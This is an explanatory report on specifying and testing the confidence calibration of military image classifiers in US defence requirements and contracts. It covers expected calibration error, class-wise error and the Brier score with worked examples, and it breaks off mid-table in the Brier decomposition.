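# Writing calibration acceptance criteria into military AI requirements and contracts

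## Calibrated confidence and what an acceptance criterion contains

A calibration acceptance criterion is a term in a requirement or contract that sets how closely a classifier's confidence must match how often the classifier is right, and how the buyer will check this before taking delivery. A classifier is software that sorts inputs into categories. Given a picture of a vehicle, it returns a label such as "truck" or "tank" and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability that the label is correct.

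Suppose a program office is buying a classifier that sorts vehicles in drone imagery into ten classes, one of which is "missile launcher". For each image, the software computes ten raw scores, one per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number becomes the confidence. For example, an image might get 0.93 for missile launcher, 0.04 for truck, and a total of 0.03 for the other eight classes.

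Softmax guarantees only that the scores add up to 1, so images with a launcher score of 0.93 may not show launchers 93 percent of the time. The only way to check is to collect such images and count how many show launchers.

### Calibration and accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of its labels that are correct equals the confidence, or P(label correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. For example, 70 percent of the labels it gives at 0.70 are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. A single image either shows a launcher or does not, so a single 0.93 can't be well or badly calibrated. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats calibration as a property of a whole dataset. For any group of outputs, the calibration gap is the mean confidence minus the share correct.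 A positive gap means the classifier is overconfident, because it is right less often than its confidence implies.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, regardless of the confidence reported with them. A classifier can do well on either accuracy or calibration and badly on the other, as these made-up results for two classifiers on the same 1,000 images show.

| Confidence | Classifier A: labels given | Classifier A: share correct | Classifier B: labels given | Classifier B: share correct |
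|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 90% | 200 | 99% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70% | 500 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50% | 300 | 60% |
| All labels | 1,000 | 84% | 1,000 | 77.8% |

Classifier A is more accurate than Classifier B but overconfident at every level. Users can tell from B's confidence where to expect its mistakes. Suppose a unit acts on every label with a confidence of 0.90 or above. With A, it acts on 800 labels and 80 are wrong, although A's confidence of 0.99 implied about 8 errors. With B, it acts on 200 labels and 2 are wrong, which matches B's confidence.

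A commander who knew that A's "0.99" meant 90 percent might well still prefer A, because it delivers 720 correct high-confidence labels and B delivers 198. The danger is that someone will take the 0.99 literally and plan for one error in a hundred instead of ten.

A's fault may also be fairly easy to fix. A vendor can use temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step. A suitable constant lowers the confidences without changing the order of the classes, so every label stays the same and accuracy stays at 84 percent. The correction works on the outputs, so it can be applied to a finished model. Sicking and colleagues caution that the benefit of such after-the-fact corrections may not carry over to data unlike the developer's.

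### Why the number matters in military use

Drones can collect more imagery than analysts have time to look at, so people and software use confidence to decide what analysts review. They drop labels below a minimum confidence, rank the rest for the analyst's queue, and forward the most confident ones directly. In the vehicle example, the system forwards labels at or above 0.90, the action threshold, without analyst review. In a test on 10,000 images, the classifier labels 200 of them "missile launcher". If it is overconfident on those 200, false launcher reports bypass the analyst who would have caught them, and if it is underconfident, real launchers wait in the queue behind trucks.

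Sicking and colleagues describe a civil example of the same design problem, a factory where software inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a human inspector. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the plant defective. They also separate passive uses of uncertainty estimates, such as logging how a system behaves over time, from active uses, where an estimate triggers an action. Estimates that are right on average can be enough for passive uses, but active uses need estimates that are right in critical situations, even if they rarely trigger an action. The vehicle classifier is an active use because of its forwarding rule at 0.90.

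A program office that has understood all this might still write the following into its specification:

> The classifier shall have an expected calibration error of no more than 0.05.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of the calibration gap across confidence levels, weighted by the number of outputs at each level. Classifier A in the table has an ECE of 0.092 and would fail this requirement, while B has an ECE of zero and would pass. A vendor could still meet the requirement with a product that should not be fielded, even though it contains a "shall", a recognised metric and a number.

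### From capability need to contract acceptance

Such a sentence appears in the middle of a series of documents, each written by different people. In US practice, the order is roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who writes it | What it would hold for the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability need | The military service that will use the system | Units must learn of missile launchers in time to act, with few false reports |
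| System specification | The program office's engineers, often with vendors drafting the lower-level parts | Required performance of the classifier, including its calibration |
| Test plan | The program's government test team; vendors often draft detailed procedures | Which images to use, who labels them, how to score the outputs |
| Contract acceptance | The contracting officer, on the program office's technical advice | The conditions for accepting or rejecting the delivered software |

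Calibration belongs in the second row. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the use of AI as a design choice that should not appear as an explicit capability requirement, so a sponsor who asked for calibrated classifier outputs would be putting a design decision into the statement of need. The sponsor should instead give the engineers an operational limit on how many false launcher reports a unit can absorb. Without that figure, any limit on calibration is a guess. Even with it, deriving a limit for the classifier is difficult. Sicking and colleagues discuss an automated car, where the natural limit is a tolerable rate of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. They describe turning that rate into a limit for one object-detection network inside the car as an unavoidably qualitative process that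 needs extra assumptions. The same will be true of false launcher reports, and the program office should write its assumptions down.

Early wording also tends to carry over into later documents. US programs designate their most critical performance attributes as key performance parameters, which must be measurable and testable, according to *Key Performance Parameter*, a page on AcqNotes, a reference site for acquisition staff. AcqNotes' *Acquisition Program Baseline* explains that the side that will use the system develops these parameters, the program manager writes them into a baseline for the program, and a senior official called the milestone decision authority approves the baseline. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.85* (2020), an instruction for major programs, the baseline lists the parameters verbatim, so if the sponsor's figure for false reports is vague, the baseline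 will be vague too.

The first row of the table is changing. In August 2025 the Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), under which a joint council had validated the services' requirement documents. It left each service responsible for its own requirements. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the successor process to 15 January 2026. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* reported on 3 December 2026 that the services were still finalising their reforms. Program offices should expect new document names and approvers, but somebody will still have to turn a need into a specification and the specification into a test.

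### Threshold and objective values

US requirements usually give two values for a performance attribute. The threshold is the minimum acceptable value, which AcqNotes describes as set with cost, schedule and technology in mind. The objective is the goal. In a glossary entry from an older Joint Staff instruction, the Department of Defense defines it as the level beyond which further gains are not worth the additional spending, and allows the two values to be the same when exceeding the minimum would bring no useful improvement. One sample requirement in *Requirements Rationale Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), specifies a data link between an attack aircraft and a drone at a distance of no less than 50 km (threshold) and 100 km (objective).

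This "threshold" is a pass mark for the product, whereas the action threshold of 0.90 is a setting inside the product. A classifier specification is likely to contain both, so its drafters should state which one they mean each time they use the word.

The habit of setting two values, a threshold and an objective, also matters for calibration because it allows trade-offs. The Department of Defense expects that as programs learn more about how an AI system performs, they will be able to trade a shortfall against one threshold for performance beyond an objective elsewhere, so long as the mission still succeeds. That is sensible for a data link that falls slightly short on range but is excellent in every other respect. With a classifier, someone could argue that excellent calibration on trucks makes up for poor calibration on launchers. A program office that does not accept that trade has to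 say so in the criterion.

### The parts of a criterion

Sicking and colleagues, from two Fraunhofer research centres, Volkswagen and the University of Bonn, propose turning every quantitative requirement on uncertainty into one or more acceptance criteria. Each criterion consists of a data specification, a quality measure and a threshold value.

The paper illustrates the data part with a car that should overtake a cyclist only when it is highly certain of keeping at least a metre's distance. A test on general traffic images would provide little evidence about this case, so the specification has to call for images with at least one cyclist in them, mostly at short distance and mostly on urban roads. The measure reduces a complicated mismatch between probabilities and events to a single score, which always loses some information. The paper compares this to flat maps of the globe, none of which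 can preserve areas, shapes and distances at once, and recommends looking at several measures together. The limit depends entirely on the use. A gambler can live off a win rate of 50.1 percent, while a safety-critical system that works in 99.9 percent of situations may still need a fallback for the remaining 0.1 percent. The same measure can also have different limits on different data.

The three parts are enough to design a test, but a contract needs a fourth, the pass rule, a statistical rule for turning test results into acceptance or rejection. It is needed because a test on a finite number of images gives only an estimate. Suppose the classifier's "missile launcher" labels are correct 90 percent of the time in the long run. In a test that yields 200 such labels, the share correct will fall between about 86 and 94 percent about 19 times in 20, varying by chance with the images in the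 set. That swing of about four points either way is nearly as large as the five-point limit. Without a pass rule, buyer and vendor can agree on the data, the measure and the limit, run the test together, and still disagree about whether the product passed.

Set against these four parts, the weak sentence turns out to contain rather little.

| Part | What the sentence supplies | What it leaves open |
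|---|---|---|
| Data | Nothing | Which sensors, altitudes, weather and camouflage the images cover; how many launchers they contain; who collects and labels them; whether the vendor may see them beforehand |
| Measure | "Expected calibration error" | Whether to score only the winning label or all ten probabilities; whether to average over all 10,000 outputs or only the launcher labels at 0.90 and above; how to group outputs into bins |
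| Limit | 0.05 | Where 0.05 came from; whether it is a threshold or an objective; whether it must hold in each operating condition or only overall; whether overconfidence and underconfidence count the same |
| Pass rule | "No more than" | Whether the measured value must be under 0.05, or the upper end of its margin of error; how many images the test needs; whether a vendor that fails may try again, and on which images |

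Even an honest vendor can resolve each of these in its own favour, because it will usually be working to a deadline with a test set and a software package's default settings already to hand.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, give a useful general standard: requirements must be well-defined, complete and valid if meeting them is to show that a system has the property the buyer wanted. Filling in the right-hand column of the table would do much to make a criterion well-defined and complete. Validity is harder, because a precise criterion can still specify the wrong thing. Sicking and colleagues advise drafters to ask whether a system could fully meet a criterion without serving its purpose. They also suggest having several experts write criteria independently, so that one drafter's oversight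 does not end up in the contract.

The weak sentence fails that check. The same paper notes that a constant estimate that ignores the input can produce a small calibration error over a whole dataset. Say the vehicle classifier is right on 92 percent of the 10,000 test images, and the vendor overwrites every confidence with 0.92. The mean confidence now equals the share correct, so the expected calibration error is zero and the product passes. Since 0.92 is above the action threshold, the system then forwards all 10,000 labels without analyst review, including the 800 that are wrong.

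## What defence guidance asks for at present

No public military document appears to set a numerical limit on a classifier's calibration error. The closest US guidance is a framework for testing AI models that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published in April 2024. One of its questions is whether a model's estimated uncertainty is "properly calibrated". The framework is not binding, and a tester can't answer the question until someone has decided which outputs to check and how much calibration error to tolerate.

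### The metrics in the operational test manual

Programs must follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, meaning tests of whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The manual applies to every part of the department and every way the department buys systems. It excludes generative AI and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it clearly covers the vehicle classifier.

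The December 2024 text still seems to be the current one. The official list of manuals, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as late as July 2026 and shows no change to this manual since 9 December 2024. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.)

The manual requires a program's test strategy to include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and to explain how the program will derive additional metrics and tailor them to its mission. For the vehicle classifier, the three named metrics are as follows.

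| Metric | Meaning for the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all 10,000 labels that are correct |
| Precision | Share of the 200 "missile launcher" labels that are correct |
| Recall | Share of the launchers in the test images that the classifier labels "missile launcher" |

The manual does not mention calibration, and none of these three metrics can measure it, because they all ignore the confidence attached to a label. If 160 of the 200 launcher labels are correct, precision is 80 percent regardless of confidence. The calibration gap, however, is 0.02 if the mean confidence across all 200 labels is 0.82, and 0.17 if it is 0.97.

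Still, a test team that measures precision already knows which of the software's labels are correct. To measure calibration, it also needs the confidence for each of those labels, which the software already produces.

The clause on additional metrics is the natural place for a calibration criterion, and a program office can use it without a waiver or new policy. The office can argue that a system which forwards labels at 0.90 confidence without review needs a metric that shows whether about 90% of such labels are correct. But an office could also comply by adding some other metric and never comparing confidence with results.

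Two other provisions matter for calibration, though neither was written with it in mind. The manual directs testers to concentrate on the model as part of the whole system, and to consider what happens when developers compress or convert a model to run on different hardware. Compression can shift confidences while leaving most labels unchanged, so a team that checks only the labels after compressing the classifier to fit on a drone could miss the harm to calibration. The test strategy must also list operational performance metrics that testers will need to re-evaluate after fielding, as sensors, data and threats change. A calibration limit that protects a forwarding rule is a good candidate for that list.

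### Advice on choosing a metric

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, by contrast, is advice. It is for government teams who test systems while vendors are still designing and building them. Its section on classifier metrics covers accuracy, precision, recall, scores that combine precision and recall, such as F1, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For launchers, this curve plots the share of launchers found against the share of other vehicles wrongly labelled as launchers, as the cutoff for applying the label changes. The curve depends only on the order of the classifier's scores, so a vendor could inflate every launcher score and get the same curve if the images stayed in the same order.

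The guidebook is more useful on how metrics go wrong. In one example, a program rewards the vendor of a chemical-agent detector for a high probability of detecting attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms rise, possibly until the detector is unusable. The vendor who overwrites every confidence score with 0.92 responds to the same kind of incentive. The department warns that the wrong metric can do more harm than no metric, and advises testers to find out what developers are maximising and what the contract rewards.

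The department also notes that machine-learning errors often follow no predictable distribution, and that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. It therefore expects most such systems to need separate assessments of average and worst-case performance, perhaps by different methods. An expected calibration error over all 10,000 images is an average, so by the department's reasoning a program office should also want a worst-case measure.

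Any requirement must also be testable, by which the department means that the program can afford the test and carry it out. Comparative requirements are hard to test. "Detects targets as well as humans" does not specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether the system must match that human's peak or average performance. A requirement that the classifier's confidence be "as reliable as an analyst's judgement" would have the same problem.

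The guidebook cautions that fixing evaluation criteria too soon can interfere with development, because developers usually train several models before they get a satisfactory one. This is a fair objection to putting a calibration criterion such as 0.05 into a solicitation before anyone has seen a model, but a much weaker one to stating which outputs matter and how many false launcher reports a unit can tolerate, since neither depends on the model.

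### Calibrated trust

The guidebook mostly uses "calibrated" to describe a user's trust in the system rather than the system itself. The Department of Defense considers trust properly calibrated when the user's reliance on the system matches how well it performs. Relying on it too much is automation bias, and relying on it too little is algorithm aversion. The suggested remedies include training users and restricting who may use the system.

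The Department of Defense manual also uses "confidence" in this human sense. It lists "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" among the things testers should evaluate.

Users can have calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated model. For example, an analyst may have learned that an overconfident classifier is right only 90 percent of the time when it reports 0.99. Conversely, an analyst might ignore a classifier whose confidence is accurate. Testers would check a requirement that the system "support calibrated trust" by studying users, and they could get good results while the model's confidences remained wrong. In the vehicle example, the analyst's learned caution gives no protection above 0.90, because the system forwards those labels without involving an analyst.

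According to the guidebook's summary of CDAO's advice on human users, testers should compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information a system provides with what its users need, across operational conditions. That would cover a confidence score, but the drafter still has to choose the measure and the limit.

### Allied and civil documents

Allied guidance doesn't seem to supply the missing number either. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, include reliability, which means that AI applications should have well-defined uses and be tested and assured within those uses throughout their lives. The US principle of reliability is almost identical. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that such principles will be hard to turn into testable quantities, because good metrics for them are not well established.

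Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 publication on dependable AI in defence, has more force than a statement of principles because Ministry of Defence teams must follow the directions in the first part of a Joint Service Publication.

Civil standards are a more promising source of definitions. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification, covers methods for measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers. Citing such a document can prevent arguments about how to compute a measure, but the program office would still have to set its own limit.

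### Where a performance threshold now belongs

The guidebook's chapter on requirements was written for the old joint process, JCIDS, which the Joint Force Requirements Process has since replaced. According to a summary by AFACPO, a website on defence acquisition, a Joint Staff instruction set up the new process and gave the Joint Requirements Oversight Council a new charter. The process works at a much higher level than that of a vehicle classifier, concentrating on joint operational problems, the design of the future force, and the needs of the combatant commands, which run military operations.

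It is less clear which document now contains the threshold and objective values in each service. Even under the old process, JCIDS, a classifier's performance would have been left to the individual program. The Department of Defense guidebook lists force protection, survivability, sustainment and energy as the four key performance parameters that JCIDS made mandatory, and none of them concerns whether a classifier's labels are correct.

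After the reform, the limit on false launcher reports should still belong in the service's requirement document, whatever the service now calls it, and the calibration limit in the system specification, because this split doesn't depend on who approves the need. If the program later dropped the classifier and hired more analysts, the limit on false reports would still apply, but the calibration limit wouldn't, because there would be no classifier to calibrate.

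### Who will write the criterion and who will check it

The Department of Defense manual requires a program's own test team to include AI experts, help determine the model's performance metrics, and advise on requirements and contracts. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for department-wide guidance on defining testable AI requirements. The operational test office, DOT&E, issued the manual and oversees testing of the programs on its oversight list.

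Both central offices have been short of people. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in October. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised positions as of February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The plan's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.

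DOT&E's staff losses bear more directly on testing. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts after a May 2025 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It had 45 positions by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO found in a separate report on the office that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO also warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", Breaking Defense reported.

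Under current guidance, a program office can still write a good calibration criterion, but people outside the program are less likely to notice a bad one. An official with too many programs can quickly confirm that a test strategy lists accuracy, precision and recall. The same official would need more time, and some statistics, to see that a limit of 0.05 on average calibration error barely tests the calibration of 200 launcher labels among 10,000 outputs.

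The vendor will also have more influence over the wording if only it has the relevant expertise. A program office without a statistician should borrow one before issuing the solicitation. The office should also write the criterion so that a tester who had no part in drafting it can run the calculation and get the same answer.

Programs could also help one another. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Because there is no standard calibration clause, even a few past criteria, each with a note on how the test went, would help the next drafter.

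### The cases for speed and for testing

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. AFACPO summarises the aim as delivering capabilities faster than adversaries can adapt, using trusted data, rapid iteration and modular systems.

The reorganisations have a similar rationale. The department moved CDAO, which used to report to the deputy secretary, into its research and engineering branch. Some analysts warned that this could bury the department's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the transfer had let the office move much faster. Hegseth's memorandum on DOT&E projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News. GAO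 accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

In the vehicle example, there is a good argument for releasing the classifier quickly. Until it is in use, imagery piles up and some launchers go unseen. An early release also produces images from real operations, which may reveal more than further tests on old ones. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends short cycles of development and testing, with users involved early.

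In arguing for testing, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. Good testing helps the military ensure that systems work as intended and that operators understand the systems' strengths and limitations. The push for speed also makes calibration more important, because one way to move faster is to let software act on confident outputs without waiting for a person. When people review fewer outputs, more depends on the software's confidence being accurate.

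The two cases conflict less over calibration than over testing in general. A test of accuracy on 10,000 images can record a confidence for every label with almost no extra work, so comparing confidence with accuracy takes some analysis but no additional flights. If the classifier is overconfident, temperature scaling may fix it with little effort. Most of the effort goes into collecting enough images of launchers, which a program has to do anyway if it wants to know its precision on launchers.

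## What expected calibration error, class-wise error and the Brier score measure

Once a test team has recorded the confidence of each label and whether the label was correct, it needs a formula to turn those records into a number. Lane (2025), who works for the British defence technology company QinetiQ, describes 82 such formulas in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* and estimates that about ten new ones have appeared each year recently. Expected calibration error (ECE), class-wise error and the Brier score are among the most familiar, and each has several definitions that give different values on the same data.

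Ten images are enough to calculate all three measures by hand. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the classifier has only three classes and gives identical probabilities to all images that receive the same label.

| Label given | Images | Launcher probability | Truck probability | Tank probability | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 2 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1 launcher, 1 truck |
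| Truck | 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 4 trucks |
| Tank | 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 2 tanks, 1 truck, 1 launcher |

Seven of the ten labels are correct. The launcher labels are badly overconfident, since only one of the two is right, while the truck labels are underconfident.

### Expected calibration error

In its usual form, ECE takes account only of the winning label and its confidence. The tester proceeds as follows:

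1. Sort the outputs into bins by confidence.
2. In each bin, subtract the share of correct labels from the mean confidence.
3. Drop the minus signs and multiply each gap by the bin's share of all outputs.
4. Add up the results.

As a formula, with the sum running over the bins:

> ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |mean confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives an early definition that uses ten bins. If the bins have equal width, the predictions in the small data set fall into only three of them.

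| Bin | Labels in it | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 4 tank | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 truck | 0.85 | 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2 launcher | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 | 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.17. With five bins instead, the truck and launcher labels fall together between 0.8 and 1.0, where the mean confidence is 0.883 and five of the six labels are correct (0.833). The gap in that bin is 0.05, which contributes 0.03 to the ECE. The tank labels still contribute 0.02, so the ECE is now 0.05. Changing the number of bins therefore takes the same outputs from far above a limit of 0.05 to just meeting it.

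The wide bin appears well calibrated because opposite errors cancel inside it. The two launcher labels overstate by 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total, and the four truck labels understate by 0.15 each, or 0.60 in total. Step 2 averages these errors before step 3 drops the signs, which leaves a net overstatement of 0.30 across six labels, or 0.05 per label.

Errors that cancel within a bin can hide a classifier's failure. In an example adapted from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025), 750 of 1,000 images show launchers, and a classifier reports a launcher probability of 0.74 for every launcher and 0.76 for every other vehicle, so it ranks every launcher below every other vehicle. With ten bins, all 1,000 outputs land between 0.7 and 0.8, where the mean probability is 0.745 and the share of launchers is 0.75, so the ECE is 0.005. With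 twenty bins, an edge at 0.75 separates the two groups and raises the ECE to 0.385. Lane gives 10, 15 and 20 as the usual numbers of bins, so a tester could report either figure and be following normal practice.

Other choices matter too. This is how the ECE of the ten images varies:

| Bins | Gaps | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of equal width | Absolute | 0.17 |
| Five of equal width | Absolute | 0.05 |
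| Two of equal count, five images each | Absolute | 0.05 |
| Ten of equal count, one image each | Absolute | 0.36 |
| Ten of equal width | Squared, with a square root at the end | 0.22 |
| Ten of equal width | Squared, with no square root | 0.0505 |

The 0.36 is an artefact of the binning. In a bin with one image, the share correct can only be 0 or 1, so any confidence in between produces a gap, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Using too many bins therefore creates spurious errors, although using too few hides real ones. Lane reports one experiment with 5,000 outputs in which 14 bins worked best.

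Equal-width bins work poorly for neural networks, which tend to be very confident. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) reports a test of an image classifier on a standard collection of small photographs, in which nearly 92 percent of the confidences fell in the top bin, 0.9 to 1.0. ECE on such data is close to the gap in that one bin. Equal-count bins would divide the crowded region more finely, and Lane reports that they generally give less biased estimates. However, their edges depend on the test data, so an edge will fall on the action threshold of 0.90 only by chance. To keep forwarded and reviewed labels in separate bins, a program office should fix an edge at 0.90 and state that an output of exactly 0.90 belongs in the bin above.

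Squaring the gaps gives large errors more influence. The launcher labels account for about half of the absolute ECE of 0.17 but 80 percent of the squared total. That may suit a program, but "squared" is ambiguous. Lane's formula takes a square root at the end, while *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) defines a squared ECE without one. On the ten images, the two conventions give values that differ by a factor of more than four.

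In theory, the true ECE compares each confidence with the long-run share of correct labels at exactly that confidence. Chatterjee and Barber explain that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of it from a finite test without assumptions about how the errors vary. Newer estimators reduce the problem but don't remove it. So instead of asking for "the ECE", a contract has to specify a calculation, ideally as a short script that both sides have run on the same sample file before the test.

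The contract should also fix the calculation before anyone sees results. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for correcting confidences and found that their ranking changed drastically with the calibration measure. A vendor that can choose the measure after seeing the results can probably find one that favours its product.

### Class-wise error and error by label

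ECE computed on the winning label leaves out every other probability. The third row of the data set includes a launcher that the classifier labeled a tank, while assigning a probability of 0.15 to launcher. The calculation above does not use that 0.15, though an analyst searching for possible launchers might well want to rely on it.

Class-wise error treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For launchers, the tester compares the launcher probability of all ten images, whatever their labels, with the share that really show launchers. Each row of the data set can serve as a bin.

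| Label given | Launcher probability | Share that are launchers | Gap | Weighted size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 | 0.09 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.02 |
| Tank | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

The launcher error is 0.15. The same procedure gives 0.174 for trucks and 0.064 for tanks. Many software packages and papers report only the average over classes, which is 0.129 here.

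That last step, averaging, discards the per-class errors the program office needs. Suppose the full ten-class classifier has an error of 0.15 on launchers and 0.01 on each of the other nine classes. The average is 0.024, less than half of a 0.05 limit. Lane gives a general formula that weights each class by importance, so a program could count launchers more heavily. Setting a separate limit for each class that matters is simpler and avoids having to justify the weights.

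Even the separate launcher figure can miss large relative errors. Most vehicles are not launchers, so most launcher probabilities will be close to zero, and errors in them will be small in absolute terms. Lane notes that a probability of 0.001 where the true share is 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten but adds almost nothing to a calibration error. Some variants drop probabilities below a small cut-off, such as 0.01, to keep them from dominating the result.

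Gupta and Ramdas propose a different remedy: grouping outputs by the predicted label as well as by confidence. In their example, a patient is told that they probably have a certain disease, with probability 0.6. The patient wants to know how often that diagnosis is right when the system gives it with 0.6 confidence. Learning that the system's diagnoses at 0.6 are right 60 percent of the time across all diseases is little help. Similarly, a unit that receives "missile launcher, 0.95" needs to know how often that label is right at that confidence.

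Grouping by label brings the ten-image ECE back to 0.17, even with five bins, because the gaps on launcher and truck labels can no longer cancel out. It also separates out the 0.45 gap on the launcher labels, which is the figure of most interest.

Gupta and Ramdas found this effect on real data. Labels predicted with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 looked almost perfectly calibrated as a group, but within that range the classifier was right about 20 percent of the time when it predicted one particular class and about 90 percent when it predicted another. Across four networks, the calibration error by predicted label was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

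Correcting a model's confidences can widen the gap between its ECE and its class-wise error. Nixon and colleagues tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy the developer observed at similar confidences on other data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015 but the class-wise error only from 0.224 to 0.181. Under an ECE limit of 0.05, that correction would turn a failing product into a passing one while most of the class-wise error remained.

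### Maximum calibration error

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, regardless of how many predictions the bin contains. It is the obvious candidate for the worst-case measure that the Pentagon's test guidebook encourages, and Lane considers it best suited to safety-critical uses.

On the ten images, the largest gap is 0.45 with ten bins and 0.05 with five, so it depends on the bins even more than ECE does. It also gives a bin with two images the same weight as a bin with two thousand. An image with a confidence of 0.6 that is alone in its bin produces a gap of at least 0.4, whether or not the prediction is correct. The largest gap may also lie in a bin so rare that a test of practical size never detects it, as Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*. A limit on the maximum therefore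 needs a minimum number of images per bin, and the program has to collect enough launcher images to reach that minimum in the high-confidence bins.

### The Brier score

Every measure so far compares group averages. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, starts from individual outputs and needs no bins. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a launcher?", it is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

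> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. The launcher labelled as a launcher contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and the truck labelled as a launcher contributes (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The four images labelled as trucks add 0.01 between them. The launcher labelled as a tank adds 0.7225, and the other three images labelled as tanks add 0.0675 between them. The total is 1.705, and dividing by the ten images gives a launcher Brier score of 0.1705.

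A tester can also score all three probabilities for each image. Summing the squared differences over the classes and averaging over images gives 0.455. Lane notes that the original definition works this way and ranges from 0 to 2, while modern usage divides by the number of classes. Dividing by three gives 0.152 here. With the full ten-class classifier, the two conventions would differ by a factor of ten.

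The Brier score is attractive in a contract because a vendor can't expect to improve it by reporting probabilities that differ from its best estimates. If the true probability that an object is a launcher is q and the classifier reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. ECE isn't strictly proper, because a vendor can lower it by replacing every confidence with the classifier's overall accuracy.

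The same expression shows a drawback of the Brier score. Hoessly (2025) observes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score. The increase is the same whether the probability is too high or too low. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overstated risks by 0.1 had the same median score, 0.176, as a model whose errors of 0.1 went up and down at random. The difference between these models would matter a great deal to a unit that receives false launcher reports.

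### Murphy's split

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to divide a Brier score into three components:

> Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so despite its name, lower values are better and zero is best. Resolution measures how much the share of launchers varies between groups of outputs with different probabilities. Higher values are better because they mean the classifier separates likely launchers from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the test set.

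Two of the ten images show launchers, so the base rate is 0.2 and the uncertainty component is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The other components come from the rows of the data set.

| Label given | Weight | Squared calibration gap | Squared distance from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 0.2 | (0.95 − 0.50)² = 0.2025 | (0.50 − 0.20)² = 0.09 |
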